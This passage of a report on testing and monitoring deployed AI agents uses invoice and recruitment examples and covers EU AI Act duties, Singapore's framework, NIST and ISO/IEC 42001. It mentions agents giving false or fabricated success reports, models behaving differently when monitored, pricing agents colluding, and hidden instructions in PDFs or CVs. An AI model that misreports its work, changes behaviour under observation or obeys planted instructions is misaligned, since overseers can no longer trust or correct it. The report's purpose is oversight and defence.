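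Failures in deployed agents can go unnoticed for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, the system stored an error page by mistake, and the model turned it into a plausible report about a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face. People reading the output found about 70% of the failures, while 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks mostly reported no problem.

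Those numbers understate how well automated checks work, because Wu included only incidents that the checks had missed at first. The study also covers only one system, and its operator classified the incidents with an AI model's help. Its account of how checks fail is still useful. In a review of 15 incidents, the operator's governance checks had prevented none, but once updated they could block 87% from recurring. Another 67 checks had been running empty commands for months, so they could only pass. Companies should therefore introduce faults on purpose from time to time to test whether their checks detect them.

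Faults can also go undetected when tests pass. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks on security-focused tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, including security omissions that ordinary software tests did not catch.

The best defence is to check the result instead of relying on the agent's account of it. Each night, ordinary code can compare the bank statement with the approved orders and list every payment without a matching order, every duplicate payment and every invoice that the agent marked as paid but the bank never processed. This wouldn't catch a forged invoice that matches a real order, but it would catch most false reports of success within a day. Advani also recommends direct checks like these where the stakes are high.

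### Measuring drift

To detect drift, the manufacturer first needs to know how much its figures vary when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) studied this variation by giving two models the same prompts 20 or 30 times. If the invoice agent's true referral rate is 4%, the rate on a day with 2,000 invoices will usually fall roughly between 3.1% and 4.9% by chance, so a rate of 9% would be unmistakable after one day.

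Monitoring tools mostly rely on two standard statistics, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of measurements, such as processing times before and after a date, by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The Population Stability Index compares the shares of cases in each category. It multiplies each category's change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, then adds up the results. If referrals rise from 4% to 9% of cases, the index is 0.04. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, so a tool with that setting would not flag the rise, even though the share of referrals more than doubled. The company should set its own thresholds.

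Drift in the error rate is much harder to detect. If the rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the clerks' random sample would contain about six failures over 75 days instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In that time, the agent would have made 150 more wrong payments than at the old rate.

Developers also change models without renaming them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A company can check for such changes by running the same few hundred old invoices through the agent every week. If live referrals rise while the results on the old invoices stay the same, the incoming invoices have probably changed. If the results on the old invoices change too,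 the agent is more likely the cause.

The same paper offers the most careful method for measuring changes in a model's behaviour. It first compared two samples from an unchanged model to confirm that the method measured no difference, and then trained models on medical advice with a rising share of subtly harmful answers. The method could detect shifts of a few percentage points. The change was concentrated in a few types of behaviour, so an overall score across all types would have missed it.

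One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers showed no shift until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A company that shortens its agent's reasoning to save money should therefore repeat its tests at the new setting. The experiments used two small models that the researchers had deliberately changed, so the results are weak evidence of how often such drift happens in practice.

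There is almost no good evidence on agent drift over months of real work. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but it simulated all 847 workflows. Such figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so a company shouldn't use them to decide how often to check a real agent.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues wrote the broadest survey of these problems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories. The invoice agent examples in this table are invented.

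| Category | What it measures | For the invoice agent | A reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of correct payments | Known correct answers are late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Delays and failed bank connections | Logs are scattered across systems |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether clerks understand why they received an invoice | People ignore requests for feedback |
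| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Instructions hidden in PDFs | Models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Required approvals | Rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Late payments to small suppliers | Measures of benefit are undeveloped |

Some problems affected every category. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and it was often unclear what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. Measures designed for one use often don't suit another. Companies that use a model can't see how it works inside, while its developer may not know how they use it. Participants also mentioned competitive pressure to release products quickly, weak incentives to report incidents, and a shortage of qualified staff.

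The survey leaves basic questions open, including who should monitor, who should fix what monitoring finds, and whether the amount of monitoring should depend on risk. Participants also disagreed or had no answer on how often to monitor (one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?") and whether to monitor on a schedule or after particular events.

Some of these questions have reasonable answers for a single agent. How often to review it can depend on how fast damage accumulates. With two failures a day, a monthly review lets about 60 wrong payments build up, so the manufacturer should reconcile payments daily and run extra tests whenever the model or instructions change. Responsibility is harder to assign because the accounting department knows which payments were right, the IT department holds the traces, and the developer knows when the model changed. One named person needs access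 to all three kinds of information and the authority to stop the agent.

The survey records what experts found difficult, not how often each problem occurs. Its literature review ended in June 2025, before most of the agent studies described here. It is therefore stronger evidence that companies lack agreed methods than that no good methods exist.

### Privacy and cost

A complete trace of an invoice run contains names, bank details and private correspondence. Nannini and colleagues point out that invoice agents process employees' and suppliers' data, so the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies. Keeping every trace forever would create a second store of sensitive data for attackers to steal. Kaptein and colleagues suggest giving auditors wide access to the record of decisions, but letting only people investigating an incident see the contents of each step. Oswal and Cadeddu's system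 goes further for actions it doesn't recognise, storing the names of the data fields but never their values.

Removing values from a log also removes evidence. An investigator can't find a payment to the wrong account if the log records only that the agent filled in a field called "account number". The manufacturer could store a keyed hash, a scrambled code that lets a program check whether two account numbers match without revealing either. Full details could stay in the payment system, which needs them anyway.

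Traces also record what employees do. The log shows which clerk approved a payment, when, and how many seconds the clerk took, so a company can easily end up monitoring its clerks as well as the agent. Team-wide figures are usually enough to check whether approvals are meaningful. The company should tell clerks what it records and look at individual records only for a stated reason.

If each run has 15 steps, the invoice agent produces 30,000 records a day. No person could read that many, but a program can search them easily, so the volume of logs matters less than it may seem. Agents can inflate this number because they may keep retrying an action after it is refused. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore keep one running entry for each type of unrecognised action instead of adding one for every attempt.

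Monitoring an agent of this size takes little computing time. Advani's word-frequency program took about a millisecond per run and a model judge about four seconds, so even the judge could grade all 2,000 runs in a little over two hours. Staff review would take longer. A clerk spending ten minutes on each of the 22 daily alerts from the alarm described above would need almost four hours. That is reasonable for an agent that makes payments, but hard to justify for one that drafts meeting notes.

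## What does the EU AI Act require before and after deployment?

The EU AI Act requires detailed testing and monitoring for some AI systems and almost none for the rest, depending mainly on what the system is for. The strict rules therefore cover an agent that ranks job applicants, even if a recruiter makes every decision herself, but not an agent that pays 2,000 invoices a day on its own.

### How the Act classifies an agent

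The Act has no category for agents. The European Commission considers them covered by the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (one that serves many different uses), so the rules for systems and models apply to agents too. A model's autonomy and use of tools can lead the Commission to designate it as posing "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. The duties of a company that deploys an agent depend far more on the agent's intended use than on its autonomy.

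The European Commission describes four classes of AI system in its answers to common questions about the Act. The Act bans some practices outright, such as using AI to detect employees' emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must make clear that people are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes no requirements on the remaining systems. An estimate made while the Commission was preparing its 2021 proposal put 85% of AI systems in this last class, but the figure is only a rough guide because companies did not yet have today's kind of agents.

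An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the Annex III list exhaustive.

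The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish these guidelines, but it did not release a draft until 19 May. It took comments on the draft until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. That version will not be binding because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it needs good written reasons.

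### Why the invoice agent escapes

Annex III does not list paying suppliers, so the invoice agent is not high-risk, however large the payments. The nearest entry is credit scoring, but the draft limits it to individuals, so a system that assesses only companies' finances falls outside it. The Act's high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a manufacturer that pays a forged invoice loses only its own money. If the agent emails a supplier's staff, the transparency rules in force since August 2026 probably require it to make clear that they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act requires little else.

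The manufacturer could still end up with a high-risk system if it used a related agent to choose freelance engineers by their response times and ratings. The draft classifies an almost identical example, involving self-employed lawyers, as high-risk. An agent that compares the freelancers' written offers would usually not be high-risk, provided it evaluates the offer and not the person.

Annex III also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the manufacturer used an AI system to score how carefully each clerk reviews payments, that system could be high-risk even though the agent that makes the payments is not. Counting each clerk's rejections with ordinary code is probably less likely to be classified as high-risk, since not every program counts as an AI system. Data protection law still applies to both the scoring and the counting.

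### Why the recruitment agent does not

Suppose the manufacturer also uses an agent to read job applications, score them and pass the best 20 to a recruiter. Annex III covers systems for recruiting and selecting people. The draft classifies such a ranking tool as high-risk even when recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions.

Adding human approval doesn't change a system's classification. The draft calls the intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III, and the Act already requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The range of actions an agent can take doesn't affect its classification either. A recruitment agent is high-risk even if it can only read CVs, and a live bank connection doesn't make an invoice agent high-risk.

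A system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, checks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider, meaning the body that develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, for example by predicting their reliability or performance at work.

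The draft's recruitment examples show how fine the line can be.

| Task | Class in the draft |
|---|---|
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt |
| Checking a professional licence against an official register | Exempt |
| Organising information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Writing a job description from skills a recruiter has listed | Exempt |
| Writing a job description and choosing the required skills | High-risk |
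| Searching professional websites for suitable candidates | High-risk |
| Scoring applicants' answers in an online assessment | High-risk |

The two job-description tools could run on the same model with the same access rights. They differ in whether a person or the system decides what the job requires. The distinction is sensible, but an employee could remove it by adding one sentence to an agent's instructions.

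General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their suppliers advertise them for almost anything. The European Commission proposes to treat such a product as high-risk if its documents and marketing present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the agent screening CVs. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to exclude recruitment clearly in all their material. A company that still uses the agent for recruitment may take on all the duties of a provider, because it has changed the intended purpose.

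### Systems made of several agents

A company might try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. One could extract facts from CVs, another could compare them with the job description, and a third could book interviews. The extraction agent and the booking agent might each qualify for an exemption on its own.

The draft rules this out. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system, and a component can't keep its own exemption. The draft explicitly applies this to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A component remains exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence how anyone examines an individual case. The booking agent might meet these conditions, but the extraction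 agent almost certainly wouldn't, because the comparison depends on what it extracts.

This is the right approach for a chain of agents designed in advance, because a qualification missed in the extraction step can get an applicant rejected even if the scoring agent works well. It is less clear how the rule applies to an agent that finds and calls other agents while it is running. Providers must classify a system by its intended purpose before release, when they may not know which other agents will take part. A provider could reduce the problem by giving its agent a fixed list of agents it may call and classifying the whole list.

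### Duties before release

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendments left the core duties largely in place.

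Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design where technically feasible. The recruitment agent, for example, could mark down applicants with career gaps and so disadvantage people who took time off to raise children.

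The provider must also set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance and test the system against them before release. This is a strength of the Act, but Article 9 sets no thresholds itself and requires only that they suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify, for example, whether an error rate just below 1% is acceptable in a recruitment system.

The Act requires earlier tests only "as appropriate", so it makes only one of the proposal's two validations compulsory. Testing before release mostly falls outside the Act, so the provider can test a prototype on old applications, subject to data protection law. This exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Shadow running on live applications might count as such a test, even if recruiters never see the agent's scores, so the provider should check before starting.

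Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. This makes a recruitment agent harder to test than an invoice agent. The clerks' past payments are a fairly good standard for judging the invoice agent, because most of them were correct. Past hiring decisions may have been unfair, and a recruitment agent that reproduced them perfectly would repeat any unfairness in them.

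Articles 11 to 13 require the provider to write technical documentation before release, though smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. The system must be able to log events automatically, and its instructions for use must state the accuracy measured in tests, the circumstances that could reduce it, and the arrangements for human oversight. The general logging rule lists purposes for logs, such as identifying risks and helping with later monitoring. It does not require a full trace of every tool call, but providers of agents should record one.

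Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, again without giving a number, and resilience to errors and attacks. The attacks it lists include inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. An applicant could attempt this by hiding an instruction in white text on a CV, so the attack tests for invoices can be adapted to CVs. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can understand, override and stop them.

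Finally, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. Article 43 lets providers of recruitment systems do this themselves, so nobody independent has to examine the recruitment agent before release. The provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark found on many European products, and registers the system. A substantial modification later requires a new assessment. Authorities can investigate after release and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

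### Duties after release

Once the agent is in use, the Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, the body that uses the system.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collects and reviews experience from use to find necessary corrections | Monitors operation on the basis of the provider's instructions |
| Logs | Keeps those it controls for at least six months | Keeps those it controls for at least six months |
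| Risk to health, safety or rights | Investigates the cause and informs the authorities | Informs the provider or distributor and the authorities; suspends use |
| Serious incident | Reports it to the authorities | Immediately informs the provider first, then the distributor or importer and the authorities |
| People | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent overseers; tells affected workers and their representatives |

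If the manufacturer builds the recruitment agent for its own use, it is both provider and deployer and has the duties in both columns. Banks can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A recruitment agent is most likely to cause the last of these, by discriminating. In the Act as first adopted in 2024, Article 73 gave providers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These limits run from when someone becomes aware of the incident. Discrimination usually shows up only in statistics, so it may never be reported if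 nobody compares the results for different groups.

The original Act also required the Commission to write a common template for providers' monitoring plans. In its proposal for the 2026 amendments, the Commission asked to remove the prescribed harmonised plan to give businesses more flexibility. The amended Article 17 still requires every provider of a high-risk system to set up, run and maintain a monitoring system. Providers should check the current wording of Article 72 before choosing a format for their plans. Flexibility lets providers suit the plan to the system, since a recruitment agent and a power grid need very different plans, but it will also make it harder for authorities to compare plans and notice what is missing.

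Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. This duty also begins on 2 December 2027. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version.

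Companies with agents already in operation may have more time to comply. The Act covers high-risk systems released before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The draft guidelines, which predate the final amendments, give the cut-off as 2 August 2026. Agents change so often that few companies can expect to rely on this exception for long.

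### The supplier and the user each see half

The Act's division of monitoring works only if the provider and the deployer share what they know, because either may miss a problem alone.

Suppose a supplier sells the recruitment agent to 50 companies, and each receives applications from 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified. At each company, the agent invites 20 of the men and 15 of the women. A gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time even if the agent treated both groups alike, so a single company couldn't conclude much from its own results. Across all 50 companies, the agent would invite 1,000 men and 750 women, a gap that chance could hardly explain. The supplier could easily detect the bias, but only if its customers sent it their results.

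The Act requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant", and the deployer's article in Osborne Clarke's amended text doesn't define this further. Contracts should therefore specify what deployers send. Monthly counts of men's and women's applications and invitations would be enough to find this bias, and they contain no names. The provider would still have to compare the two groups within each company first, because the companies may be hiring for very different jobs.

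The provider of an agent also needs information from its suppliers, for example when the agent gets a new version of its model. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its model and other components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement does not apply to suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

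The largest gap arises when a company uses an ordinary agent for a high-risk purpose. The original supplier must normally give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, and the draft guidelines encourage suppliers to do so. A company that ignores such an exclusion could be responsible for proving the safety of an agent whose inner workings it can't examine. That may be a fair penalty for the company, but it doesn't protect the applicants the agent assesses.

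Published information is unlikely to fill the gaps that contracts leave. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 leading agents, found that most of their developers share little information about safety and evaluations. The Act will require the instructions for use of high-risk systems to include accuracy figures. The manufacturer has no right to such figures when it buys an invoice agent, so before signing a contract it should ask for test results, known failures and advance notice of model changes.

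### The late standards

The Act leaves it to harmonised standards to define words such as "appropriate". These standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, which is useful for a company that assesses its own compliance.

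The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. By 21 October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. If the standards remain late, the Commission may issue common specifications instead.

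Companies shouldn't wait for either. A quality management standard describes how an organisation should run its processes, so it can't establish how often a particular agent misranks applicants. Even an accuracy standard would probably leave the provider to set the threshold for each use. Collecting a representative set of applications and a baseline from shadow running takes months, and the company will need both whatever the standards contain.

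### The case for regulating by use

The best argument for the Act's approach is that harm to other people depends mostly on how a system is used. The same model can write product descriptions and reject job applicants. A rejected applicant did not choose the system, may never learn why it gave her a low score, and has much less power than the employer. The manufacturer already has a strong reason to be careful with its invoice agent, because it chose the agent, bears most of the losses and can switch it off. The European Commission adds that a limited list keeps the rules proportionate and avoids unnecessary burdens on most systems. Regulating by use also means the law doesn't have to define "agent", a definition that would probably be out of date within a few years.

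This argument works well for recruitment but less well for agents with broad powers over other people's money or data. If the invoice agent wrongly withholds payment from a small supplier, that supplier may be unable to pay its staff. An internal search assistant that leaks a personnel memo harms the person described in it, but searching company documents is not a listed use. Other laws, such as contract and data protection law, offer some protection, but they don't require anyone to test or monitor an agent as the AI Act does.

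Classification by use also doesn't account for what makes one agent more dangerous than another in the same job, such as whether it can undo its actions. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider a system's autonomy and the reversibility of its results when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, but these factors don't affect the class of an individual agent.

The Act therefore requires monitoring only for some agents, as the proposal does, but it selects them on different grounds and does not require validation of the rest. A company that relied only on the Act's classes to plan its oversight would monitor the recruitment agent closely but could leave the invoice agent unmonitored with access to its bank account. The company would do better to monitor every high-risk agent as the law requires and then rank the others by the damage they could do.

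EU institutions may pay more attention to agents. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents outside groups and companies, discussed agents as a possible subject for its work. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. Supplier payments fit none of them, so bringing the invoice agent under the high-risk rules would almost certainly require the Parliament and the member states to amend the Act again.

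## What do Singapore's framework, NIST and ISO ask of companies?

The EU AI Act requires almost nothing of the manufacturer's invoice agent. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers such agents in detail and gives payments as an example of actions that may need a person's approval, but no company has to follow it. *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists it among Singapore's non-binding guidelines and calls it the world's first framework designed specifically for agents.

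NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, are older than Singapore's framework and cover all kinds of AI. Like Singapore's framework, both are voluntary. All three describe sensible activities, but none sets a level of performance that an agent has to reach.

### Singapore's four dimensions

IMDA groups its advice into four dimensions: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end-user responsibility. A company is supposed to go through them more than once, reassessing the risks if monitoring turns up an anomaly and tightening the agent's limits if necessary.

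The risk assessment covers how bad an error would be and how likely it is. Besides scope, reversibility and autonomy, IMDA lists access to sensitive data, exposure to outside systems, task complexity and the tolerance for error in the line of work. The invoice agent is risky on most of these factors because it handles bank details, makes payments that are hard to recover and reads documents written by strangers. But IMDA doesn't weight the factors, so companies can't tell from the list whether an agent that reads confidential files is riskier than one that makes small payments.

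IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. For the invoice agent, the map would show how text from a supplier's PDF can reach the agent's memory, the order database and the payment request. The manufacturer then needs to add a check wherever that text could change a payment without passing one.

For accountability, companies need to decide who does what. In IMDA's illustration, senior managers define what agents may be used for, cybersecurity teams attack the system to find weaknesses, and product teams build, test and monitor the agent. This division is efficient, but the people who build the agent also judge most of its results. If an outside supplier provides the agent, IMDA suggests contract terms on security and performance. If the supplier can't provide logs of tool calls, the company should consider another product or give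 the agent less access.

The end users include the people who deal with an agent and the employees who work with it. The manufacturer should tell suppliers who write to the invoice agent that it is an agent and whom to contact when it makes a mistake. The clerks need training, including practice at processing invoices by hand. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do work that agents have taken over. If the clerks can no longer process invoices themselves, the manufacturer can't switch off a faulty agent without stopping payments.

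### Limits and tests before launch

IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary software to limits written into an agent's instructions. An agent may ignore an instruction not to edit bank details, but it can't edit them if the software doesn't give it permission. When a company has to rely on less dependable limits, IMDA advises it to add monitoring or human review. This advice is useful because it directs oversight to the agents with the weakest limits.

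Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and a central system should issue and track these identities. As a rule of thumb, no one should be able to give an agent more access than they have. For example, a clerk who may not release payments above €10,000 could not authorise an agent to do so. This rule would also have prevented the in-house legal assistant's leak. IMDA acknowledges that current technology makes this difficult. Most access systems are designed for one user with fixed permissions, but an agent may act for several people or create further agents.

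IMDA asks companies to test the whole run, and also to repeat tests, vary the data and make small changes to the inputs so that rare behaviour is more likely to appear. It also asks for joint tests of agents that work together. It doesn't suggest how many repetitions are enough, and it leaves each company to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

### What replaces constant supervision

IMDA admits in both versions of the framework that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". It therefore recommends firm limits on permissions, which reduce the number of things that can go wrong. People approve actions only at checkpoints, and automated alerts cover the rest of the agent's work.

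IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the task. Users may add their own. IMDA lists payments among its examples of irreversible actions, so a literal reading would have a clerk approve all 2,000 of the invoice agent's daily payments, which is the kind of supervision IMDA considers impractical. Elsewhere, IMDA describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, which is surely more workable, but the company has to choose the amount. A limit of €10,000 might send a clerk 40 invoices a day, and a limit of €500 more than 1,000. The framework doesn't discuss where to set this limit, although it largely determines how much oversight the agent gets.

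If no approver can be reached, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, version 1.5 advises refusing the action by default.

IMDA asks companies to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while for a serious one the company might suspend the agent until somebody has examined it. After a catastrophic failure, the company may have to shut the agent down and use a fallback. IMDA also recommends that companies keep testing after launch and update the tests with what they learn from monitoring.

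IMDA also wants records of failed runs to be impossible to delete, so that nobody can hide a mistake. Data protection law may require a company to erase personal details eventually, so the company should keep those out of the permanent record.

### What version 1.5 added

IMDA published version 1.0 of Singapore's framework in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, then updated it again on 5 June. The new version is nearly twice as long, partly because it includes company case studies, but has the same four dimensions.

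The largest addition to the risks concerns systems of several agents. Agents may misunderstand one another or pursue conflicting goals, as when a customer service agent offers refunds that a second agent is trying to prevent. Pricing agents at different companies might observe one another and settle on higher prices without being told to collude. IMDA also warns of "agent sprawl", in which a company creates agents faster than it can track them. Two new risk factors are the complexity of the whole system and the use of agents from outside suppliers, which a company may be unable to inspect.

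In version 1.0, IMDA asked companies to give each agent a unique identity. Version 1.5 adds that other systems should be able to verify that identity cryptographically and that permissions should normally expire. It also adds advice on choosing between types of control and on reviewing changes to an agent.

Human oversight is the clearest example of what the update added and what it left out. In version 1.0, IMDA told companies to train approvers and regularly audit their effectiveness, but didn't explain how. Version 1.5 lists measures such as approvers' rejection rate and response time, but doesn't specify when a rejection rate is too low. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean poor checking, because if the invoice agent is right 99.9% of the time, a clerk who checks perfectly will reject only one payment in 1,000.

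Baker McKenzie, another law firm, says the new version gives clearer practical guidance and advises companies to compare their own controls with it. Voluntary guidance often gains influence this way, because after an accident, a company that ignored it might struggle to explain why.

### Singapore's testing kit

IMDA has since turned part of the framework into a more practical tool. On 14 October 2026, it released a starter kit for testing agents, as Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. The kit helps companies design tests, analyse logs and check whether an agent reached the right result in an acceptable way, including which data it opened and whether it respected its permissions. More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents contributed, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

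On the same day, IMDA announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others. To qualify, a company has to show technical competence, a track record and sound finances. A manufacturer that doubts its own team's judgment can hire an outside tester but isn't required to. Accreditation is evidence about the tester, not about any agent it has tested.

The government may introduce stronger safeguards. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that Singapore is working on stricter protection as systems become more autonomous. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that a minister told Parliament a month later that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents.

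### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its framework in January 2023, before most companies had any agents. It sorts the work into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities, *Map* covers the system's purpose and risks, *Measure* covers the tests and other evidence, and *Manage* covers the decisions that follow from them.

Before deployment, a company measures the system's performance in conditions similar to those of its intended use, documents how far the results generalise, and then decides whether to deploy it. Shadow running on live invoices would fit the measurement step well, and the deployment decision resembles the proposal's second validation. There is no equivalent of a separate prototype validation, although companies can apply the functions at any stage.

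After deployment, the company monitors the system's behaviour in production under a plan that covers user feedback, incidents, changes and retirement. Someone must be responsible for switching off the system if it performs inconsistently with its intended use. The company also schedules reviews of its risk management at intervals it chooses.

NIST's framework explicitly leaves risk tolerance to the organisation. The same text can therefore apply to a hospital and a games studio, but a company that tolerates a lot of risk can follow it without improving its agents much.

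### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST adapts its general framework to particular technologies and industries through documents called profiles, and issued one for generative AI in 2024. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated in September 2026, also lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

The page's title uses "SI" because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. An "SI agent" in a recent NIST document is therefore not necessarily more capable than any other agent.

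NIST began a programme for agents in February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. These do not include an agent-specific profile of NIST's risk framework, so companies should plan to adapt the general text themselves. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) encouraged companies to comment early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

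By late 2026, much of this work was still at an early stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is finished, but its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

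The gaps are larger for ordinary deployers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST's agent programme has thus made more progress on security and identity than on how reliable an agent should be before a company deploys it.

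### ISO/IEC 42001

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. Unlike the other two texts, it allows certification. An auditor from an independent certification body examines the management system, and the certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

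The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people and society. It decides what to monitor, how and when. It also carries out internal audits, and senior management reviews the system at planned intervals. When something goes wrong, the organisation must look for the cause and correct it.

An annex lists more specific controls. Under one, the organisation should define and document how it tests an AI system and which criteria it applies. Others cover monitoring the system in operation and keeping event logs at least while it is in use. The organisation may leave out a control if it justifies this in writing. For the invoice agent, an auditor would expect a test plan with criteria, a monitoring procedure and evidence that employees follow both.

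### The three texts compared

| | Singapore's framework | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with optional certification |
| Testing before launch | Whole runs, tool calls, procedures, errors, and agents working together | Performance in conditions similar to real use | Tests and criteria that the organisation defines and documents |
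| Monitoring after launch | Continuous logging, alerts and further tests, with priority for high-risk actions | Monitoring in production under a plan | Monitoring, internal audits and management reviews |
| Basis for proportionality | Likelihood and impact of errors | The organisation's risk tolerance | The organisation's risk criteria and impact assessment |
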